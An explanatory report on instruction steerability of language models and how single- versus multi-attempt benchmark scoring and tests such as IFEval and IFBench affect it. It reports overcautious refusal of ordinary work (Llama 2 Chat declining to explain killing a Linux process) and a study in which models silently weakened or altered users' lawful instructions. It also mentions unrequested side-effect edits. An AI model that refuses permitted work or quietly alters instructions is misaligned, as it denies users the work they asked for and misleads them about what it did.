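# How steerable language models are by instructions, and how benchmark design affects it

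## What it means to steer a language model by instructions

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people control them mostly by writing instructions in ordinary language. Steerability is how closely a user can bring a model's output to a goal with such instructions, across many different goals. A model can be capable but hardly steerable, for example if it writes excellent business English no matter what users ask for.

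### Prompts, system prompts and chance

The text that a user sends to a language model is a prompt. Most products that run on a language model also send it a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, compares the developer's instructions and the user's prompt to a function and its arguments in a programming language. The developer's instructions set the rules and take priority, and the user's prompt supplies the input. In one of the guide's examples, the developer asks for JavaScript that runs in Internet Explorer 6, with variable names in a certain style and no formatting around the code. A user who then asks how to declare a variable for a last name should get one line of older-style JavaScript and nothing else.

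Many instructions concern style, including length, tone, layout and the persona in which the model writes. They look simple but often don't produce what the user wanted. *DIAL* (2026) opens with a user who asks how vaccines work, adds "Keep it short", gets an answer that is too short, and has to rephrase. It proposes a numerical setting for how strongly the model applies an instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the equivalent guide for Claude, advises developers to state what they want rather than what they don't want, and to give reasons. For example, a ban on ellipses works better with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud. The guide also warns that the prompt's formatting can influence the answer's, so removing formatting marks from the prompt can reduce them in the output.

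Researchers also use "steering" to mean changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) and *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) both use the word this way. Ordinary users of a commercial model have no access to its activations, so here "steering" means directing a model through what the user writes.

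The same prompt can also produce different outputs. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the text. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as non-deterministic by default and explains that developers can make them mostly repeatable by setting a "seed", a number that fixes the random draws.

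So an instruction has a success rate. If it works 80% of the time, someone who tries it once will probably conclude that it works, but a company that sends it 10,000 times a day will get about 2,000 failures. This is why researchers report rates such as pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. The rate also depends on the version of the model. OpenAI warns that even snapshots within one model family can give different results, and recommends that developers tie a finished application to one dated snapshot.

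### From base model to assistant

The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers turn it into an assistant through further stages, collectively called post-training, and each stage can change how the model responds to instructions.

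The usual next step is instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. The model learns to treat a request as something to carry out, but it also learns whatever else the examples have in common, such as their typical length and layout. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong. Post-training data come in many separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and each set contains accidental patterns that its makers don't notice but the model learns. Some models, for example, reject true facts when the question is in a particular format. A user can trigger such a habit by wording alone and has no way of knowing that it exists.

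Learning from human preferences instead starts with people comparing two answers to the same request and choosing the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant's default behaviour for everyone therefore reflects what raters liked on average. Because the reward model is only an approximation, training too hard against it exploits its errors. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, teaching material on this method, describes how Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) on the grounds that harming living beings is unethical. The lecture attributes such failures largely to an overly cautious period of development rather than to the limits of the method. This seems fair, because the same procedure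 with different preferences would have produced a different default.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the human judge. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, the program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts that pass. Anything the program does not check can change during training. If it checks only that code runs correctly, it gives the same reward to a three-line fix and to a fix that also rewrites half the file. But developers can also have the program check whether the model followed instructions. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to rewrite texts, using a program to reward it for how close each rewrite came to the requested reading difficulty and formality. The model got closer to its targets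 but still made changes that nobody had requested. Whether RLVR helps or harms steerability therefore depends a good deal on what the program checks.

### "More formal but shorter"

Suppose a tenant writes a chatty 200-word letter to a landlord about broken heating and asks a model to make it more formal but shorter. The model can succeed or fail at three different things.

The model might return a polished 300-word letter that sets out the dates, the tenant's rights and a polite deadline. It is an excellent letter to a landlord, so the model has done the task well, but it has followed only half of the request.

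The model might instead return 60 stiff words that omit the day the heating failed. This reply is shorter and more formal, so it passes any test of instruction following, which measures only whether an output satisfies the explicit instructions in the prompt. A program could confirm the length by counting words. Even so, the letter is less useful to the tenant than the original.

Steerability describes how a model behaves across the whole range of goals that users may have. Suppose a tenant wants a message to their landlord that is about 120 words long and formal, but in plain vocabulary because the landlord reads English slowly. A model that uses long Latinate words whenever it is asked to be formal will miss that goal, even if its reply is formal and short. The harder vocabulary is a side effect, a change in the output that the user did not ask for. Another user may want a text less formal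 and longer, and a third may want it more formal at exactly the same length, so no single reply can establish how steerable the model is.

Chang and colleagues chose this example because it is unusual. People often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but seldom for text that is more formal and shorter. Benchmarks built from real chats contain mostly common combinations, so a model can score well on them while handling rare ones badly. Tests of instruction following also tend to mark each answer as pass or fail, which doesn't show how far a failed answer missed or what else changed in an answer that passed. Chang and colleagues instead sample goals evenly and measure how far the model's text is from what the user wanted, on several attributes at once. *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, argued that gains in instruction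 following may not carry over to steerability.

### What a model can produce and what a user can get

A user who fails to get the desired text may have run into either of two problems. The model may be unable to write it, or it may be able to write it and the user can't find the words that bring it out. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two with a short piece of algebra. Let $r$ be the value that a user places on an output. Write $r^*_X$ for the value of the best output that could exist at all, $r^*_S$ for the best that this model can produce, and $r(h)$ for what the user actually ends up with. Then

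$$r^*_X - r(h) = (r^*_X - r^*_S) + (r^*_S - r(h)).$$

The first bracket on the right is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. The steerability gap is hard to measure directly because it depends on both what a person wants and the best that the model could do for that person. The experimenters therefore showed people an output from the model and asked them to get the same model to make it again. The goal is then known and the model can produce it, so the producibility gap is zero and any remaining distance from the goal is a failure of steering.

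The larger of their two studies used ten models that make images from text. The 277 participants saw 554 goal images in all and had five attempts at each, and they could revise the prompt after seeing each result. Other people then rated 60% of the reproductions as unsatisfactory and said they would be "very satisfied" with only 10%. Practice helped little, as the fifth attempt came closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

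Poor descriptions explain only part of this. In 54% of cases, judges found that a participant's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it. To check how much of the improvement over five attempts came from learning, Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each first prompt without seeing the goal image or any of the results. With the same number of attempts, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with twenty attempts 87%. Much of what felt like steering to the participants probably came from having more chances to get a good image.

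The study of language models was smaller, with five models, 62 participants and 118 goals. Each goal was a news headline that the model had rewritten in a particular style. Participants saw the original and the rewritten headline and had five attempts to instruct the model to turn one into the other, without using any word that appeared only in the goal. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results (the paper's table of full results has 18%). The last attempt beat the first 47% of the time, no better than chance. One participant's goal was a mock-scholarly headline about the actor James Gandolfini's son. The first attempt produced a headline very close to the goal, ending in "Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination", but the participant kept adding instructions, and the fifth attempt produced an ordinary arts-page headline.

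I would not carry the 17% over to everyday use, and it says little about the models of late 2026.

The ban on words made the task harder than normal writing, where a user who wants the word "progeny" can type it. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from around 2024. The image results rest on far more data and show that the form of control matters as well as the model. In another study, with 500 participants and an older image model, people chose between suggested variations of a picture instead of rewriting their prompt. When reinforcement learning had selected the size of the variations, the final image beat the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% when people rewrote their prompts.

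The method also favors models with a narrow range. Its goals come from the model's own outputs, so a narrower range makes them easier to reach, and a model that could produce only one output would score perfectly. When Vafa and colleagues restricted the random seeds available to one image model, it became easier to steer but less able to match pictures from elsewhere. If post-training narrows what a language model writes, its score could rise while users with unusual goals found it harder to steer. A fair test for those users has to use goals from outside the model, such as the tenant's letter.

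### Two claims about newer models

Model developers say that newer models follow instructions better. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* described the Claude 4 models as trained to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations, and added that customers who wanted the old "above and beyond" behaviour might have to ask for it. Anthropic's current guide describes its latest models similarly. According to the guide, a model asked "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user hoped it would make them. The company has also withdrawn a feature that let developers write the opening words of Claude's answer, partly on the grounds that better instruction following had made most uses of it unnecessary. Anthropic is describing its own products in these statements and provides no measurements to support them.

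The opposing claim is that training models to score well on benchmarks has given them strong defaults that users cannot easily override. A benchmark with one right answer per question rewards a model for settling on whatever style of answer passes most often, and does not penalise it for losing the ability to produce other styles. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) attributes the problem to post-training more broadly, saying that it pulls models towards the style of a generic, educated, accommodating assistant, and that models often keep to that style when a user wants something else. That passage summarises earlier research to motivate a new technique, so it is better read as a statement of the claim than as a test.

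In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The combined rate for the other 13 models was 5.8%, and the highest rate among them was 13.8%, for Gemini 4 Neon. Both Claude models are covered by the guide that describes Anthropic's latest models as trained for precise instruction following. However, the wide spread between models makes it hard to generalize about newer ones, and a comparison between companies cannot show whether Opus 5.5 overrides its users more than its predecessors did.

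Both claims could be true. A model might keep to word limits and formats more reliably than its predecessor and still be harder to move away from its usual voice or judgement. Developers also do not want models to follow instructions purely literally. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for models that go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive, while remaining faithful to human intent. In the tenant's letter to the landlord, such a model might keep the date the heating failed without being told to, but it might also make the letter longer than requested.

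## What a single-attempt score rewards

The claim that benchmarks have made models harder to steer rests partly on arithmetic. Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each task and report the share it gets right. Basic probability is enough to work out which habits raise that score and which lower it.

### One attempt, several attempts, every attempt

Suppose each of a model's attempts at a prompt succeeds with chance $p$, independently of the others. Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is then $p$. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, is $1-(1-p)^k$, because all $k$ fail with chance $(1-p)^k$. Pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed, is $p^k$.

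$$\text{pass@}1 = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

A benchmark reports the average of one of these over all its prompts.

Researchers use pass@k mostly for code, where a program can pick out the attempt that works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives three example problems that an early coding model solves in one attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, the model would solve the hardest one about 39% of the time. Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Its agents handle customer-service requests such as refunds, where mistakes matter even if a later attempt succeeds.

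Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so testers run each prompt $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If two of four attempts succeed and $k$ is 2, there are six possible pairs of attempts. One pair contains both successes and one contains both failures, so the estimates are 1/6 for pass^2 and 5/6 for pass@2. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives both formulas on the condition that earlier attempts leave everything outside the model unchanged. If the first attempt cancels a customer's order, the second is a different task because it starts with the order already cancelled.

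### Two models and ten prompts

In a hypothetical test with ten prompts, Model A succeeds half the time on each prompt, while Model B always succeeds on six and never on the other four.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| pass@4 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| pass^4 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

B scores higher on a single attempt and is the better choice for a pipeline that runs unattended. Its failures are also predictable, so a company can find out which four kinds of request it can't handle and send those to a person. But a user with one of those requests won't get a good answer from B however often they retry. With A, the same user needs two attempts on average, provided they can recognise a good answer. If they can't, and pick one of four answers at random, their chance of getting a good one is still 50%.

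For any average success rate $m$, pass^k lies between $m^k$, when every prompt has the same chance of success (as in A), and $m$, when each prompt either always succeeds or always fails (as in B). GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all of eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If each task had had the same chance of success, the second figure would have been 2%. The model was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which the 61% doesn't show. *Beyond pass@1* makes the same criticism of SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing reported bugs in real software, and WebArena, which tests them on operating websites, because both score one attempt per task.

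More recent models differ a lot in this respect. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each and a full reset between attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so it both succeeded and failed on nearly four tasks in five. The gap between the two models is 15 points for single attempts (pass@1) and 37 points for success on all 20 attempts (pass^20).

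Users may not see much value in Qwen's 89.4%. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving". A twenty-sided die that passes only when it lands on one particular face fails 95% of the time, but its pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts retries when tasks are simple, an automatic check is reliable and no person has to sit through the failures. Those conditions are right for agents that change records. Failures matter less in drafting, because a tenant can skim four versions of a letter in a minute and a bad draft does no damage until somebody sends it.

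Testers also often run a single-attempt test only once, which makes the score noisy. In one run of the ten prompts, A would beat B 17% of the time and tie 21% of the time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, and found that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests has 30 questions, so one lucky answer raises the score by more than three points. A gap of that size between an old model and a new one on a small test is very weak evidence that the new one is better.

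### Which goals the test contains

The mixture of goals in a test can matter as much as the number of attempts. In the example of the letter to the landlord, suppose that all requests ask for more formal text, but 90% also ask for it to be longer and 10% for it to be shorter. A model that always writes something more formal and longer, whatever the user asked, scores 0.9, but it would score 0.5 if the test gave the two goals equal weight.

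A second model that achieves either goal 80% of the time scores 0.8 under both weightings, so it loses to the first model on the first test and wins easily on the second. Extra attempts don't help the first model's users with the rare goal, because its pass@100 there is still zero. In the ten-prompt example, the first model would look like B, with the unusual requests among the four that never work.

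Chang and colleagues describe any such test by two choices, the spread of goals and the rule for scoring each output. To get an even spread in their own test, they took texts from news stories, Reddit posts, novels and plot summaries, adjusted the sampling so that very plain and very difficult texts appeared about equally often, and set 32 goals for each of 64 texts.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because the score then depends on which attributes the testers decided to vary. They do measure how well the model covers the range of goals, which is closer to steerability. But if requests arrive in a 90–10 mix, 0.9 is the correct forecast of the share of requests the first model will satisfy, and a company that serves mostly the common request has reason to prefer that model. Weights taken from chat logs can also mislead, because people may stop asking for things that never work, and the logs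 would then understate how many wanted them.

Chang and colleagues also tested best-of-N, which generates many rewrites and keeps the one closest to the goal. This reduced side effects, whereas rewording the prompt hardly helped. So for at least some goals, the models could write the right text but, much like model A, seldom did so on the first attempt. That counts as failure in a single-attempt score, and most users would also consider it failure, because they don't have a program that measures how far each rewrite is from their goal.

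### Guessing and asking

A tenant gives a model a letter and writes "make this shorter" without saying whether the dates can go. The model can guess or ask. Let $q$ be the chance that the most common reading is the right one. In a test with no user to reply, guessing earns $q$ on average and asking earns 0, because the model hasn't produced a finished letter. If a user answers and the model then does the job properly, asking earns $1-c$, where $c$ is the penalty for the user's time and irritation. Asking is then better whenever $c$ is less than $1-q$. With $q$ at 0.7 and $c$ at 0.1, asking earns 0.9 and guessing earns 0.7 when a user is there to answer, but asking still earns 0 in the test without a user.

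Asking isn't always better, since users can often correct a bad guess. If a correction lowers the score by $d$, guessing first has an expected score of $1-(1-q)d$, which is higher than the score for asking when $(1-q)d$ is less than $c$. For a short letter, $d$ might be 0.2, and guessing scores slightly higher than asking, 0.94 to 0.9. For an agent about to delete files or email the landlord, $d$ is much larger, and $c$ is small by comparison.

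Scoring one attempt also affects how a model should guess. A model that always takes the common reading scores 0.7, while one that takes it 70% of the time and the other reading 30% of the time scores only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If each model gets four attempts and only one has to match what the user wanted, the first still scores 0.7 but the second scores 0.92. Pass@1 therefore rewards settling on the likeliest reading, and pass@k rewards variety. This difference underlies the worry that benchmarks narrow what models write, and researchers have measured falls in pass@k after RLVR. But variety is a poor substitute for steering, because once the tenant says that the dates must stay, a steerable model keeps them on the first attempt and gains nothing from varying.

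Benchmark makers mostly try to keep unclear requests out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says two experts should independently agree on whether an attempt at a task has passed. It cites a task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, whose instructions called for a script without specifying where to save it, although the grader checked only one location. Removing such tasks is fair to the models, but it also removes the cases in which a well-chosen question would help. A model then gets no credit for asking only when it needs to, even though it still loses points for asking needlessly. Single-attempt tests can avoid this by including a simulated user, such as the customer in Li and colleagues' test, who withholds some facts until the agent asks for them.

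### Credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a closely related argument about facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", guessing has a higher expected score than declining to answer whenever the guess has some chance of being right. They found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench and IFEval, a test of instruction following. The tenth, WildBench, gives at most partial credit for "I don't know".

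Their remedy is to penalise mistakes and to state the penalty in the prompt. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model that is right with chance $p$ expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$ a mistake costs three points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 short factual questions. They added a precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The precaution lowered every model's accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing a point for each mistake, every model scored better with the precaution than without it, and Gemini 3 Pro rose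 from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution even though it reduced errors.

A stated penalty is also an instruction, though, so it helps only if the model responds to it. Moon (2026) tested this on 12 versions of small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have raised it, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold. The four larger models in the 2026 paper abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that never answers.

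Training may teach models to follow stated confidence targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a single model that learned to behave differently for different targets. But Moon found that a 7-billion-parameter model did not consistently follow thresholds absent from its training.

The argument applies only partly to unclear requests. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that their definition of an error doesn't cover such requests, giving the example of a user who asks about phones, means landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. The grading problem is the same, since the 2026 paper lists requests for clarification among the replies that earn no credit. But "I don't know" ends the exchange, while a clarifying question can lead to a complete answer after one more message. A penalty for wrong answers would stop a test from rewarding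 wild guesses at what the tenant meant, but to give a good question full credit, the test also needs someone to answer it.

### When one attempt is a fair test

A single-attempt test can reward models for following instructions if it checks whether they did. Suppose a request contains a task and three constraints. One model does the task correctly 90% of the time and meets each constraint 95% of the time. Another does the task correctly 95% of the time but meets each constraint only 80% of the time. If pass@1 counts only the task, the second model scores higher, 0.95 to 0.90. If pass@1 also requires all three constraints to be met, and failures are independent, the first model scores higher, 0.77 to 0.49.

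Such a test can also cover side effects. In Li and colleagues' office tasks, an agent fails if it makes a change nobody requested, such as altering the wrong customer's record, even if it also does what the customer wanted. These checks work because a database shows exactly what changed, but an unwanted shift in the tone of a letter is harder to detect automatically.

Many users also get only one attempt. A company that sends a model thousands of requests a day will not read four versions of each reply, and a customer on a support line expects the first refund to be correct. These users benefit from a high pass@1 on requests like their own, and even more from a high pass^k, but little from a model that finds one good answer in twenty attempts. So the arithmetic gives no general reason to think that single-attempt scoring works against steerability, though such scoring does when the test leaves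 out the user's constraints, rare goals or any chance to clear up an ambiguity.

### What newer models do with more attempts

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that newer models solved a wider range of tasks and were also more consistent. If the pressure to score well on one attempt had only turned models of type A into models of type B, we would expect greater consistency but no wider a range. The study, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It ran each model five separate times on every task under each set of conditions, with far more computation than usual and permission to submit multiple answers.

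The study counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, and measured reliability as the share of runs on those tasks that found a solution. With each model generation, more tasks came within reach on all five benchmarks and on a sixth set, made up of cybersecurity tasks. Reliability grew on all of them except HealthBench, which consists of medical questions. This measure of reliability is more lenient than pass^k because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is right.

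Repeated submission raised the success rate on all five benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). In one condition the software reported to the model whether each submission was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

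The scores without feedback somewhat overstate the models' performance, because they count a run's best submission even if the model later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, most scores fell. HealthBench scores fell the most because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A user would then need to know which version to keep.

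On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting a fixed amount of computation across ten fresh runs instead of using it all in one long run. This may be partly because newer models solve more tasks on the first attempt, which leaves fewer for extra runs to solve. The pattern is rough, since the study covers only six models, and it could also reflect better use of a single long run. It does weaken the simple explanation that developers raised first-attempt scores by narrowing the range of models' outputs. However, nearly all of these tasks have a right answer that the tester fixed beforehand, and none asks a model to serve users who want different things from the same text. "Incorrect" also gives a model much less information than "keep the dates and lose the second paragraph", so the study cannot show whether newer models make better use of a user's corrections.

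### From scores to training

A scoring rule can change a model only if developers select or train models by that score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), if the checking program gives 1 to an attempt that passes and 0 to one that fails, the average reward equals pass@1 on the training problems, and standard training pushes it up. But those problems may not resemble the public benchmarks, and the model also goes through training stages with other goals.

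Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI when they did the work, write that scores are "effectively optimized" throughout development, including in the choice of data and algorithms. An Anthropic guide describes tests as a source of "metrics researchers can optimize against", but it also describes internal tests of whether the company's coding agent is concise and whether it builds more than a task needs. Those tests are much closer to what a frustrated user would complain about. Neither company says how much weight a public pass@1 score carries relative to these internal tests. A developer could reward first-attempt success in one stage of training and well-judged questions in another, and the formulas are compatible with any mixture of the two.

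## Tests with instructions that a program can check

A test of instruction following needs a way to decide whether each output followed the instructions. People do this slowly, and a language model acting as judge makes mistakes. A short program can count words or look for a banned one in a fraction of a second, and it gives the same result every time. But it can only check instructions that leave almost nothing to interpretation, so these tests use instructions such as "write three bullet points" or "use no commas".

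### How IFEval works

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, which became the standard test of this kind. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, covering length, keywords, capital letters, layout, language and punctuation. They wrote each prompt by attaching one to three random instructions to an ordinary request. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and checked every prompt by hand.

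One prompt asks for a rap that tells professionals how to get babies to sleep through the night. The answer must have a title in double angle brackets, at least two passages highlighted with asterisks, and a postscript that starts with "P.P.S". The program looks for text between double angle brackets, counts the passages between asterisks, and searches for the postscript. It doesn't check whether the answer is a rap, is about babies' sleep or addresses professionals, so an answer consisting only of a title, two highlighted words and "P.P.S" would pass.

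Suppose a prompt asks for a rap with a title, a postscript and more than one highlighted passage. A model writes a good rap with a title and a postscript but highlights only one passage. The instruction-level score is the share of instructions followed, so this answer scores two out of three. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction, so this answer scores zero. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions but followed every instruction on only 76.9% of the prompts. The gap tends to grow with the number of instructions per prompt, because each one is another chance to fail.

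Zhou and colleagues also score every answer strictly and loosely. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" fails if the model puts that sentence in bold, because the formatting marks break the match. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the answer, including the original, made by keeping or removing its asterisks, its first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and its last line in every combination. The model gets credit for an instruction if any version passes. This keeps harmless extras from failing an answer, but it also passes some answers that break the instruction. For example, a 305-word story meets a 300-word limit under loose scoring if its first line has ten words.

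Which score matters depends on how the answer will be used. A person can ignore "Sure, here it is:", but software that expects only data may crash on it. The choice of score can also change the result a good deal. *STAIF* (2026), which proposes a training method, reports all four scores for GPT-4.1 on a harder test called IFBench, ranging from 38.7% (whole prompts, strict) to 47.5% (single instructions, loose).

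### Why IFBench replaced it

In 2023, IFEval scores differed widely between models. Google's PaLM 2 Small got 43.1% of prompts completely right, 34 points less than GPT-4. A year later, *Eureka* (2024) found that the strongest models of each family scored 80–82% overall, and close to 100% on some types of instruction, such as answering in a given language. With 541 prompts, chance typically moves a score near 80% by about 1.7 points, so the test could no longer rank the strongest models.

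Scores that high could mean that models had learned to follow instructions in general, or only the 25 in IFEval. According to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), many developers' technical reports describe producing training data for this skill, and the report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes building such data from IFEval's list of constraints.

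Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), built IFBench to test how models handle constraints they haven't practised. They collected ideas for constraints from users, wrote others themselves, and kept 58 that a program can check and that IFEval lacks. They then added these to requests from real, previously unpublished chatbot conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each. Some constraints are practical, such as keeping the word count between two limits or using a fixed template for the answer. Many others are more like puzzles, such as writing two statements for every question or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

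Leading models did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. *STAIF* reports that, under strict scoring of whole prompts, GPT-4.1 fell from 87.8% on IFEval to 38.7% on IFBench, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 86.4% to 39.7%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted, having learned the familiar constraints rather than the general skill.

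The drop alone doesn't prove this, because IFBench also uses deliberately difficult constraints. Alternating words with odd and even numbers of syllables is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model trained on neither. The IFBench paper has better evidence from an experiment in which a small model was trained on IFEval's constraint types with different numbers. For example, a limit on sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. The model consistently scored lower than the same model trained on the test's range. The constraint types were the same, so at least part of what the model had learned was tied to particular numbers.

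### IFBench scores in 2026

Scores on IFBench have since risen a lot. In May, Ai2 (2026) published results from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 77.1% and GPT-5.5 with 75.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 all scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. An Artificial Analysis staff member said in the same article that most tests in the company's general index stop distinguishing between models within about six months, but that IFBench hadn't.

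Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from the index because it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently". That reason is surprising, since more than 20 points had separated Grok from Claude in May. The company said it would keep testing new releases on IFBench. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 294 prompts five times, and the score is pass@1.

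Grok 4.3 leads the latest ranking in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each, a difference of about one prompt. None of the three is from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models lead most other rankings. All three had appeared by June 2026, so progress at the top of this test has been slow since the spring. Developers may have put their effort elsewhere, or some of the prompts that models still fail may have flaws that no model can overcome.

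### What happens as constraints multiply

IFEval has at most three constraints per prompt and IFBench at most two, but a company's style guide may have dozens, many of which apply only to certain parts of a document. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a test from AI21 Labs published in October, gives models up to 80 constraints at once. The model must write a document on a given topic, usually from an outline, and each constraint applies to only one section.

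In one task, the topic is the Ice Hockey World Championships. The history section must explain where the tournament came from and why it matters, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. Other sections have their own requirements. A program checks language, word counts, emoji, capital letters and headings. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judges whether the section covers the required content and whether any tables, lists or code match the instructions. Content and the other section constraints make up 90% of the score and the outline 10%, so a model can't score well by following the rules the program checks while ignoring the topic.

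The task generator doesn't check every constraint against the others, so it can produce requests that are possible to follow but odd. In the ice hockey example, the model has to use an English word three times in German prose, although a German writer would normally use "Turnier".

Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models on 784 tasks, with eight attempts at each task. They gave the same documents four levels of constraints, from few to many. At the highest level, up to seven sections can have up to eight constraints each. A separate set of tasks has no outline and at most ten constraints, all of which apply to the whole document. The table shows average scores for ten of the models, where 1 means every answer met every constraint. The overall score gives equal weight to tasks with and without an outline.

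| Model | Long documents, few constraints | Long documents, numerous constraints | No outline, constraints on whole document | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
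| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
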